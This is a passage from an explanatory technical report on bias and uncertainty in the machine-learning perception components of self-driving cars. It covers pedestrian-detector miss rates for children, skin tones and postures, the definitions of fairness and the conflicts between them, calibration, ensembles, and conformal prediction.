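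What the network recognises is less clear. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and altered the colours, and accuracy remained high, so they concluded that the network used more than superficial traces. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) disputes this. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and shrinking them all to one size leaves slight traces. When Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained classifiers 1,000 meaningless textures generated at a size common in one collection, the classifiers assigned 746 to 831 of them to that collection, depending on the model. The researchers then grouped real images by content, without using the dataset labels, and the groups matched the collections for only 47% of the images.

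They conclude that the collections differ far less in content than Liu and He's result suggests. The texture experiment is strong evidence that image size matters, but the 47% probably understates the remaining differences. A simple classifier trained with dataset labels on the same content features reached 67%, although some of that may come from traces of image size. Both explanations are worrying for a car maker. A network that relies on invisible traces of a particular camera or image-processing step may fail when the manufacturer changes the hardware.

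### Removing groups from the training data

Researchers can also deliberately alter a dataset and measure the effect. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) did this for face detection, the task of locating the faces in a picture. One person annotated 16,256 images with the perceived ethnicity and sex of each face. About 71% of the entries were labelled White. The researchers then trained a YOLO detector, from the same family as SMIRK's, leaving out one group at a time. They kept the number of training images constant and used the same test set throughout.

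| Group left out of training | Asian faces missed | Black faces missed | Indian faces missed | White faces missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 8.0% | 14.3% | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| Black | 8.9% | 16.5% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Indian | 9.2% | 13.5% | 8.0% | 10.6% |

Leaving Black faces out of the training data made the detector miss a larger share of them. The standard deviation of detection rates across groups, which Moussi and colleagues use to measure disparity, also rose from 2.4 to 3.3 percentage points. Leaving out Asian faces had no comparable effect. The detector trained without them missed fewer Asian faces than White ones, even though its training data was mostly White faces. A group's share of the data therefore does not determine its miss rate alone. The detector also did worst on Black faces when the training set included every group, although the researchers had matched the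 difficulty of the test images.

The experiment on sex shows that the disparity measure can fall even when a detector gets worse. When Moussi and colleagues removed women from the training data, the miss rate for women rose from 24.0% to 25.5%, while the rate for men barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.9%. The disparity halved because the detector became worse at finding women, whom it had previously found more easily than men.

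These differences are small, and the researchers report only averages of three training runs, so some may be due to chance. They also never left out White faces, which would have shown whether the largest group was as replaceable as the Asian and Indian groups.

### Fairness also needs a specification

A requirement that a component must be "fair" is no easier to test than a requirement to "detect pedestrians". Engineers have to choose a measurable definition, and three common ones are:

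- **Equal miss rates.** Among people who have the condition the system looks for, it misses the same share in every group.
- **Equal false-alarm rates.** Among people without the condition, it wrongly flags the same share in every group.
- **Calibration by group.** A given score or flag corresponds to the same probability of having the condition in every group.

*Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* uses the term "equalized odds" for having both equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Equalized odds generally conflicts with calibration when the *base rate*, the share of people who have the condition, differs between groups. Suppose a medical test misses 20% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in each of two groups of 1,000.

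| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who are ill | 500 | 100 |
| Ill people flagged | 400 | 80 |
| Healthy people flagged | 50 | 90 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 89% | 47% |

The error rates are equal, but a flagged person is probably ill in group A and has slightly less than an even chance of being ill in group B. A flag would be as reliable in group B as in group A, with no more ill people missed, if the test flagged only 10 healthy people in group B instead of 90. But the false-alarm rate in group B would then be 1.1%, compared with 10% in group A. All three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the test makes no mistakes.

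Obermeyer and colleagues chose calibration because the health algorithm's scores determined who received help. The result depended on what they compared the scores with. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so the algorithm was close to calibrated for cost, but it was badly miscalibrated for illness. An algorithm trained on a faulty label will tend to pass a fairness check that uses the same label.

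The conflict is less acute for a pedestrian detector. A false alarm about a person who isn't there belongs to no group, so engineers can concentrate on miss rates, where researchers have measured gaps between groups of pedestrians. But equality between groups is a poor target on its own, because a developer can achieve it by making the detector worse for the better-served group, as happened with women in *WIDER-FAIR*. A safer requirement limits both the miss rate for every group and the gap between groups.

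### Remedies and their limits

Removing a sensitive attribute from the inputs is the simplest remedy, but it often does little. The health algorithm, for example, was biased even though it did not use race. In an article in Stoyanovich and Wood's reader, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus explain that other inputs can carry the same information. For instance, a person's number of previous offences partly reflects how heavily the police have watched people like them.

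Collecting more data helps if the new data contain what was missing. Another million frames from the same sunny streets would still leave children at 5% of the pedestrians. Kuwajima and colleagues discuss a rule for adding data when errors are low on the training set but high on the test set, but they point out that the rule doesn't show what kind of data to add. Combining sources is a reasonable start. Liu and He trained a network on equal parts of six collections, without increasing the total number of images, and it had the best average result across all six. On each collection, however, a network trained only on that collection did better.

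In *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (2012), Khosla, Zhou and colleagues leave open whether anyone can build an unbiased dataset with limited resources. Instead of trying to build one, they train a model on several datasets, with one set of weights for what all the datasets share and a separate set for the peculiarities of each.

*Reweighting* makes errors on a small group count for more during training. In the example with 5% children, counting each child 19 times would give children and adults equal influence. This takes almost no extra computation, but it adds no information. If the dataset has only fifty photographs of children, the network still trains on the same fifty and may memorise them. Some methods need no group labels and instead give extra weight to examples that training tends to neglect. They may also emphasise mislabelled images, because those are hard to fit too.

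Weighting cannot correct a proxy that is wrong for a whole group. When Obermeyer and colleagues retrained the health algorithm to predict the number of active chronic conditions instead of total cost, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own records of 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health and cost. This reduced the bias by 84%, measured by the excess illnesses of Black patients at the same score. Both repairs were possible because the records included direct measures of illness as well as cost. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later identified the distorted target from a sample of only 1,024 patients.

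Testing each group separately shows differences that an average hides, but testers need to know who belongs to which group. *BATON* collected no demographic information, so nobody can use the released data to check fairness between demographic groups. Small groups also give imprecise results. If 50 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a test set are children, a measured miss rate of 25% for children has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Dividing the children further by weather or time of day increases the margin.

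Testers must also think of a group before they can test for it. Kuwajima and colleagues point to a catalogue of computer vision hazards, with 1,469 entries in 2019, that can remind testers of cases they would have overlooked. People entered those hazards by hand, so the catalogue contains only those somebody had already thought of.

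## Do pedestrian detectors miss some people more often?

Researchers have compared how well pedestrian detectors find people of different skin tones, sexes, ages and postures. The clearest finding is that research detectors miss children much more often than adults. The evidence for a gap by skin tone is weak, despite wide press coverage. Almost none of the evidence on any group comes from cars in service.

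### Skin tone and the fit of the box

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, used BDD100K, a collection of street images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They added skin-tone labels, which the collection lacked, using a scale designed to predict how easily skin burns. They classed types 1 to 3 as lighter-skinned and types 4 to 6 as darker-skinned. They could not label small, distant figures reliably, because even the same annotator gave different answers on separate occasions, so they kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. In the validation set, they labelled 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people themselves. Paid online workers labelled the larger training set, with three workers assigned to each person. At least two of the three agreed on 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people.

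Wilson and colleagues then tested eight versions of two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, trained on MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The result depended on how closely a detector's box had to fit the person. When a 50% overlap was enough, average precision was 92.0% for lighter-skinned people and 91.4% for darker-skinned people. When the overlap had to reach 75%, the scores were 67.1% and 55.9%. The detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. A badly placed box can give a car the wrong position for a person, but that is less dangerous than missing the person.

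The researchers checked three possible causes of the gap. Partly hidden people are harder to detect, but removing them slightly widened the gap on the stricter test, from 11.2 to 12.5 points. Darkness did not explain the gap either, since a similar one appeared in daytime images alone. At night the score was higher for the darker-skinned group, though it contained only 15 people. Lighter-skinned people also outnumbered darker-skinned people by about 3.5 to 1 in the training set, so the researchers trained a detector on BDD100K and gave errors on darker-skinned people three times the usual weight. The stricter score rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people, so most of the gap remained.

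A larger problem is that the test was small. Wilson and colleagues estimate that a score based on 100 people is accurate only to within 17 points, which is more than the gap they found. Confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. The gap appeared in all eight detectors, but the researchers tested them all on the same 100 people, so the agreement is weaker evidence than eight tests on different people would be.

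An appendix to the paper describes a better test. The eight detectors had never seen BDD100K, so its training set could serve as a second, much larger test set. On these images, the stricter scores were 62.0% for lighter-skinned people and 62.2% for darker-skinned people. A 3.5-point gap appeared only after the researchers removed partly hidden people, and it was less than a third of the gap in the smaller set.

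### Age, sex and skin tone in four datasets

In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) added age and gender labels to an existing collection of pedestrian images and tested the 24 best methods on a standard benchmark. All 24 missed children more often than adults. The differences between men and women were not statistically significant. However, newer neural networks have largely replaced most of these methods.

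*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight neural networks, of which four were general object detectors (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN) and four were specialised pedestrian detectors (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet). The 8,311 test images came from four datasets: CityPersons, BDD100K, and the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons. Two annotators independently labelled each person as male or female and as child or adult, and an arbitrator helped to settle disagreements. They labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them, so these people were relatively easy to detect.

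The researchers counted a person as detected if a predicted box overlapped the true box by more than 50%. Averaged over the eight detectors, the revised version of the study gives these miss rates:

| Comparison | Miss rates | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children and adults | 43.89% and 23.75% | 20.14 |
| Women and men | 21.52% and 20.32% | 1.19 |
| Lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people | 30.15% and 29.71% | 0.44 |

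Every detector missed children more often than adults. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The better detectors were also more uneven than the averages suggest. Faster R-CNN missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, five times the rate, whereas PRNet, the worst detector overall, missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children.

The age gap was 22.45 points by day and 25.48 points at night, but only 20.14 points overall. The overall gap can be smaller than both because detectors do worse on everyone at night, and the published rates imply that about 26% of the adults but only 12% of the children appeared in night images. The detectors missed men and women equally often by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, a statistically significant difference. Rain made little difference to the age gap, but the miss rates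 for children in rain are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the rain images included only about 20 children.

### What happened to the gap by skin tone

Li and colleagues posted the first version of their study on 5 August 2023 and had renamed it *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) by the third version, on 4 April 2024. The first version reported that detectors' miss rate was 7.52 percentage points higher for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people. King's College London publicised this figure in a press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), which attributed the gap largely to training images that contained more light-skinned people. In the revised version, the miss rate is 0.44 percentage points higher for lighter-skinned people.

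Results for dry weather from the earlier and revised versions show where the change occurred. The figures are the percentages of people missed.

| Detector | Earlier: lighter-skinned | Earlier: darker-skinned | Revised: lighter-skinned | Revised: darker-skinned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOX | 6.5 | 33.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| RetinaNet | 8.8 | 33.2 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.7 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
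| Cascade R-CNN | 5.0 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| ALFNet | 34.7 | 37.0 | 34.9 | 36.9 |
| CSP | 52.9 | 57.1 | 53.1 | 57.0 |
| MGAN | 44.5 | 47.9 | 44.7 | 47.8 |
| PRNet | 51.6 | 53.0 | 52.0 | 52.9 |
| Average | 26.1 | 33.4 | 25.5 | 25.9 |

Nearly all of the original gap came from YOLOX and RetinaNet. The average gap for the other six detectors hardly changed, from 1.2 points before the revision to 1.1 after it, so the images and skin-tone labels probably stayed much the same. The results for YOLOX and RetinaNet also changed for other groups. For example, YOLOX's miss rate for men in dry weather fell from 27.5% to 9.6%. These results cannot show whether the researchers switched to another variant of each model, changed a setting or corrected a mistake.

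The revised average still combines different results for general and specialised detectors. Over all conditions, the four general detectors missed an average of 6.2% of lighter-skinned and 3.6% of darker-skinned people, while the four specialised detectors missed 54.1% and 55.8%. Neither pattern supports a general claim that detectors fail to detect darker-skinned pedestrians.

This study is also not an independent check on the one from 2019. Only BDD100K had labels for skin tone, and the counts, 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, are exactly those of Wilson and colleagues' training set. The two studies agree on that set. When Wilson and colleagues tested detectors on it with the looser 50% overlap, the detectors also did slightly better on darker-skinned people, with an average precision of 93.2% against 90.7% for lighter-skinned people. Both studies lack a second group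 of people on whom to repeat the comparison.

### Small groups and small people

Li and colleagues' four datasets contain 19,524 labelled adults but only 591 children, of whom exactly 100 are in the daytime part of EuroCity Persons. If a detector misses a share p of n children, the standard error of the measured miss rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.44 and n = 100, this is about 0.05, so the 95% margin of error is about ±10 points. Sampling error could easily produce a gap of 5 points, but a gap of 20 points is too large to explain that way. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 children, four times as many as in all four datasets. This calculation is optimistic because it treats each child as an independent trial, when a school class crossing the road together is closer to a single trial.

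By the same arithmetic, the margin of error on the gap between the two skin-tone groups is about 3.6 points for a detector that misses about 30% of people. The revised result therefore rules out a gap as large as the one first reported, but not a gap of two or three points.

The labels are also uncertain, because annotators judged age, sex and skin tone from appearance, often from a figure not much more than 50 pixels tall. Li and colleagues' annotators agreed well, scoring between 0.80 and 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but they could still have made the same mistakes, such as labelling a short adult as a child.

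Children are also harder to detect because they are small. A person's height in an image is roughly h = fH/Z, where H is their real height, Z is their distance from the camera and f is a constant of the camera. A child 1.2 metres tall at 20 metres therefore appears as tall as a 1.8-metre adult at 30 metres. At the same distance, the child appears two-thirds as tall as the adult and, if their proportions are similar, covers less than half the area. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected pedestrians both tended to have small boxes, and they attribute the age gap to this.

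Comparing those two patterns does not show how much of the gap is due to size. To find out, researchers would have to compare children with adults who appear equally tall in the image. If the gap disappeared, a sharper camera might be the best remedy. If it persisted, the detector would probably need more or better examples of children. For safety, the relevant comparison is between children and adults at the same distance, because a child who is missed is in danger even if small size is the reason. The published gap may understate this danger because a 50-pixel minimum excludes children at shorter distances than adults, so the children who remain in the test are probably closer to the camera on average.

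### Posture and hidden legs

A much larger study avoids most of the sampling problem by comparing postures. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. The dataset already marked 17 points on each body, such as knees and elbows, and recorded whether each was hidden. A program used these points to classify posture, so nobody had to judge each person by eye.

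At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed an average of 22.5% of pedestrians. They missed people whose legs were straight and close together 6.8 percentage points more often than people with bent or separated legs, and people with straight elbows 4.9 points more often than people with a bent elbow. They also missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people facing the car and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. The last two gaps matter because people seen from the side are often crossing the road. The detectors did worse on straight elbows even though these were three times as common as bent ones in the test images. If the training images had a similar mix, the group's share of the data did not predict its miss rate, as with the Asian faces in *WIDER-FAIR*.

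The miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7 for parts of the head. Detectors are therefore weak in a familiar kind of accident, where a person steps out from behind a parked car that hides their legs. However, these figures do not isolate the effect of a single joint, since a car that hides someone's ankles often hides their knees too.

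Khoshkdahan and colleagues also checked the effect of size by repeating the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall. Every gap kept the same direction and roughly the same magnitude. Size therefore does not explain the posture gaps, though it may contribute to the gap between children and adults.

Training on pedestrian images improved some of these results and worsened others. Khoshkdahan and colleagues further trained YOLOv12-S, a small general detector, on CityPersons. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, the gap for leg position fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the gap between side and back views grew from 7.7 to 11.5. The threshold also has a large effect. ALFNet missed 7% of people when the researchers accepted every detection and 61% when they required a confidence of 0.75. Miss rates are therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and the number of false alarms.

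### Wheelchair users and other gaps in the evidence

The main driving datasets label a wheelchair user as a pedestrian, so researchers cannot use those labels to calculate a separate miss rate for wheelchair users. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) presents more than 28,000 images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, collected to help fill this gap. Graduate students acted the roles in a Montréal car park, and the camera was on a four-metre pole, well above a car's usual viewpoint. The best of seven detectors reached a mean average precision of 49.5%. The score also falls when a detector confuses the nine categories, which include a person alone in a wheelchair and a person being pushed in one, so it does not mean that the detector missed half the people.

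Other projects also focus on distinguishing types of people or equipment. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) introduces separate classes for children and for people with disability aids. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) sorts wheelchairs into two types, and its best model classified 92.1% of 194 test images correctly. Such a classifier could help a car choose the right behaviour or prepare to pick up a passenger, but its accuracy does not measure how often a car overlooks a wheelchair user in traffic.

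Wilson, Li, Khoshkdahan and their colleagues used street images from the United States and Europe, so their results cannot show how the same detectors would perform in Lagos or Dhaka.

### From research detectors to cars on the road

All these studies test detectors on single camera images. A deployed driving system may also combine several kinds of sensor and track people over time, which gives it more chances to correct an early miss. Four of the eight detectors tested by Li and colleagues missed more than a third of the labelled adults, so no company could run a robotaxi service on one of those alone.

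Jie Zhang, one of the researchers in that study, gives the opposite argument in the King's College London press release. Manufacturers do not publish the details of their detectors, but Zhang says they usually build them on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that the detectors have the same bias. Shared origins make this plausible but do not establish the size of any remaining gap, because the manufacturer's own data, training and other sensors can change it.

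Tracking does not necessarily make the system fairer, either. Faster R-CNN misses 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children. If the car fails only when the detector misses someone in five images in a row, and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is about 1 in 2.5 million for an adult and 1 in 830 for a child. Both risks are far lower than with a single image, but the child's is now about 3,000 times the adult's instead of five times. If the misses are fully correlated, as with the defaced stop sign, the ratio stays at five. Extra sensors help most when they fail for different reasons, but a child is a smaller target for a laser scanner as well as for a camera.

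The little public evidence on deployed cars comes mainly from Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 the US road safety regulator began investigating 594 Cruise vehicles over incidents in which they came too close to pedestrians. Laing and Welch (2023) wrote that the regulator had received two reports of injuries. In its initial report, quoted by 404 Media, the regulator described the total number of relevant incidents as "unknown".

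The news site The Intercept then obtained internal Cruise documents. One stated that the cars "may not exercise additional care around children" and might need to distinguish them from adults, according to InsideEVs' *Cruise's Troubles Continue*. Futurism reports that Cruise admitted an error had made its cars lose track of children but said it had fixed this, and denied that its cars were failing to detect children or take appropriate care around them. In one test, described by The Daily Beast, a car recognised a child-sized dummy but still hit it with a mirror at 28 miles per hour. A lower miss rate would not have prevented that collision, because the detector had worked.

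Cruise also said that a potential collision with a child could occur once in every 300 million miles, that it had since improved on this, and that its cars had never hit a child. Without a matching figure for adults or the method behind the estimate, nobody outside the company can use it to determine whether children were at greater risk. Crash records from a whole fleet would also take a long time to show this, because collisions with children are rare.

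Companies could settle much of the question with records of ordinary encounters, including those that ended safely. For each group of pedestrians, an outside researcher would need:

- the number of encounters, with distance, speed, lighting and how much of the person was visible;
- the moment when the complete system first reported the person, and any later periods when it lost them;
- whether the car responded in time, which would reveal failures like the one with the dummy;
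- the software version, the confidence threshold, and the method used to label people and find those the system had missed.

The last item is essential, because a system's own log omits anyone the system failed to detect. Finding those people would require either human reviewers to search a random sample of the raw recordings or a slower program to check earlier images against later ones, in which the person is closer. The dataset need not be enormous. If a system reported 1% of adults and 2% of children too late, about 2,300 independent encounters with each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Regulators could also run track tests with adult and child dummies at matched distances, without waiting for companies to release data.

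## Why a learned component's behaviour is uncertain, and how that is measured

Developers normally freeze a trained neural network's parameters before they put it in a car. From then on it performs a fixed calculation, so the same image almost always produces the same answer. The network still has *behavioural uncertainty*, which means being unable to predict what it will do on inputs that nobody has tested.

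A network's output can vary slightly between runs on the same input. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In a common 32-bit number format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums between many parallel units and may combine the pieces in a different order on each run. The effect on a network is usually tiny, but it can move a detection from just below the reporting threshold to just above it. Timing can have a larger effect, because a busy computer may skip a camera frame or pair it with a later radar reading, so a replay of the same drive can end differently. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) includes non-deterministic algorithms among the sources of uncertainty in a driving system. Conventional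 software has these problems too. Engineers can remove much of the variation by fixing the order of operations and recording the exact timing of inputs, though this usually slows the system.

### Noise and missing knowledge

Most of the uncertainty comes from the data. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Shafaei, Kugele and Osman (2018) apply to driving the standard distinction between *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. A pedestrian in dark clothes 80 metres away at night may cover so few pixels that no network could be sure what they show. More training images of the same kind would not help, although a better camera might. A car trained on one country's orderly traffic and then used in another's chaotic traffic faces epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce.

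A network can learn to estimate the noise. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, use a detector that predicts a variance σ² along with the position of each edge of a box. One common version of the training loss for a position is

(error)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

A large σ² reduces the penalty for an error, but the second term penalises a large σ² itself, so the loss is lowest when the network predicts a large variance only where it tends to be wrong. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that these estimates were related to how far away or hidden an object was and to image quality. However, the network learns the variance from the same training data as everything else, so for an object unlike anything in that data, the estimated variance may be as unreliable as the box.

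### Equal on the test set, different in use

Missing knowledge also makes the result of training partly arbitrary, because many different networks can fit the same data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this *underspecification*. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which determines chance choices such as the starting parameters. On the usual test images, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on normal images gave little indication of how well it would do on degraded ones.

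The fall in the average is an ordinary effect of distribution shift, but the spread between copies needs another explanation. If the training data alone determined a network's weaknesses, every copy would have the same ones. Pairs of copies disagreed on 16% of the normal test images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. Part of that increase comes from the choice of categories, since the copies disagreed on 25% of normal images in the categories that both collections share.

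D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences between networks that look for eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two networks that differed only in their seed had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth. A car maker that retrains a detector and gets the same test score therefore has to test it in fog again, because the new version may not behave like the old one there.

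### From the road to the safety claim

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) connects these sources of uncertainty in a chain. The environment is too complex and unpredictable for anyone to model completely. Sensors observe it imperfectly because of noise and limits on their resolution and field of view. The system then interprets these observations with algorithms, rules of thumb and learned models, all of which can be wrong. Engineers cannot fully measure the resulting errors, so they are uncertain about the claim that the system is safe. Burton and Herd call this *assurance uncertainty*.

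They also use a hierarchy of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. Suppose a detector missed 5% of 1,000 pedestrians in a test. At the first level, even if 5% were the true rate, which pedestrians it missed next would depend on chance. At the second, the sample is limited, and the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 independent pedestrians. At the third, the evidence may be incomplete, for instance because the test contained no snow. At the fourth, engineers may not know which conditions affect the detector at all. Engineers can use statistics to quantify chance and sampling error, but they must rely largely on judgement to decide whether they have overlooked a condition that matters.

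### Confidence scores and calibration

The simplest measure of uncertainty is the confidence score that a network already produces. A classifier gives each category a raw score z, and the *softmax* function converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Softmax converts raw scores of 4 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 0 for "background" into 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. These percentages are not necessarily reliable probabilities, because doubling all the raw scores would raise the first to 98.2% while "pedestrian" remained the answer. Softmax also divides the whole 100% among the categories the network was trained on, even when the image shows something else. Many detectors instead score each category separately, so they can give every category a low score, but they are not guaranteed to do so for an unfamiliar object.

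*Calibration* is the match between a component's stated confidence and how often it is right. To measure it, testers sort detections into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of detections that are correct. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, use this formula for detectors:

calibration error = Σ_b w_b |s_b − π_b|

Here w_b is the share of all detections that fall in bin b, s_b is their average confidence and π_b is the share of them that are correct. An invented example with 1,000 detections shows the calculation.

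| Bin | Detections | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of detections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 200 | 30% | 25% | 5 points | 1 point |
| Medium | 300 | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 3 points |
| High | 500 | 95% | 85% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Total | 1,000 | | | | 9 points |

The calibration error is 9 percentage points, and the detector is overconfident in every bin. The table has no row for pedestrians the detector failed to report, so a detector can be perfectly calibrated and still miss half the pedestrians. Opposite errors within a bin can also cancel out, for example if the detector is overconfident about children and underconfident about adults.

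Developers can often repair calibration without retraining the network. *Temperature scaling* divides all the raw scores by a single number, the temperature. With a temperature of 2, the pedestrian in the softmax example would get 66.5% instead of 86.7%. *Isotonic regression* replaces each confidence level with the success rate observed on a separate set of labelled data, adjusted where necessary so that a higher original confidence never gets a lower corrected value.

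Beemelmanns and colleagues tested such repairs on nuScenes, with one detector that uses cameras and one that uses lidar, a laser scanner. On familiar data, isotonic regression for each category of object reduced the camera detector's calibration error from 8.6 to 3.0 points and the lidar detector's from 15.5 to 1.9. They then simulated snow, sensor faults and other disturbances, without recalibrating. The camera detector's error after the repair rose to 7.4 points, about two and a half times its level on familiar data, and the lidar detector's rose to 7.1, nearly four times its level. Both were still much lower than the errors without the repair, which were 13.0 and 22.5 points.

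The researchers also adjusted the confidence according to how closely the network's internal description of an object resembled those of correctly detected training objects. This reduced the error only slightly with the simulated disturbances, from 7.2 to 6.9 points. It helped more when they trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error was 3.6 points, compared with 5.1 for ordinary isotonic regression and 10.1 without any repair.

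### Ensembles

D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies disagreed more on unfamiliar images. Developers use this effect to estimate uncertainty by training an *ensemble*, a group of networks with different starting points, and comparing their outputs. Suppose ten networks each estimate the probability that an image shows a pedestrian. If all ten give 50%, they agree that the image is ambiguous, which suggests noise. If five give 98% and five give 2%, the average is also 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

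Agreement among the networks in an ensemble is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks trained on the same data can all be wrong about cases the data leaves out. An ensemble of six networks also needs about six times the computation of one.

Ensembles have performed poorly in object detection. Beemelmanns and colleagues' ensembles of six networks had calibration errors of 9.1 points for cameras and 16.0 for lidar, slightly worse than a single uncalibrated network. The software had to match boxes from different networks that referred to the same object, and it tended to merge neighbouring objects such as traffic cones. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites an earlier test in which an ensemble produced ranges for the position of each box. The ranges should have contained the true box 90% of the time but did so only 21% of the time.

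### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Shafaei and colleagues proposed checking each input before the network uses it. If the input is too different from the training data, the car enters a fail-safe mode, such as slowing down or handing control to the driver. Later methods look for unfamiliar objects within a scene. In *AD4AD*, Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods that mark unusual pixels and concluded that the approach transfers well to road scenes. Their scenes were synthetic, so the result does not establish how often the methods would raise false alarms on real roads.

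Natural clutter can cause such alarms. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows two earlier methods labelling tree trunks in a forest as unknown objects. The paper's own method avoids this mistake in the scenes shown and finds armchairs, fallen branches and yoga mats on the road.

Because unfamiliar objects are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose that one frame in 10,000 contains an unfamiliar object, and that a check flags 99% of those frames and 1% of ordinary frames. In a million frames, it raises 99 genuine alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are genuine. Braking hard at every alarm would be dangerous, but ignoring most of them would lose much of the check's benefit. The check also does not catch errors on familiar objects, such as children, whom research detectors miss more often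 than adults.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a single answer into a range with a guaranteed rate of success, whatever network produced the answer. Suppose a detector estimates the distance to pedestrians. The method has four steps:

1. Engineers choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%.
2. They collect n labelled examples that they did not use in training, and calculate the size of the detector's error on each.
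3. They sort these errors and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input x with estimate f(x), they report the range from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With 99 examples and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest error. If q is 1.5 metres and the detector estimates 30 metres, the range is 28.5 to 31.5 metres. The guarantee is

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is a new input, Y is its true value and C(X) is the range. The proof rests on the assumption that the old and new examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places among all 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90.

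Exchangeability is a strong assumption for driving data. Frames from a sunny drive are not exchangeable with frames from a snowstorm, and neighbouring frames from a single drive resemble each other far more than frames from separate drives do.

The guarantee is also an average over everyone. If 5% of pedestrians are children, the ranges could contain the true value for 92% of adults and only 52% of children:

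0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%

The result would be worse wherever children made up more of the pedestrians, as with an overall miss rate. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports this kind of failure in an experiment with 26 domains. When the mix of domains changed, standard conformal prediction fell below its target in some test environments. Calibrating for the worst domain met the target everywhere, but was far more cautious than necessary in most environments.

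Engineers can instead calibrate each group separately, which requires enough examples of each. For 90% coverage, they need at least nine children, and with exactly nine, q is the largest of the nine errors. The car also has to know which group a person belongs to. Ries and colleagues handle a similar difficulty with object categories. They first predict a set of plausible categories, then use the widest range that any of them requires.

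### Conformal prediction under distribution shift

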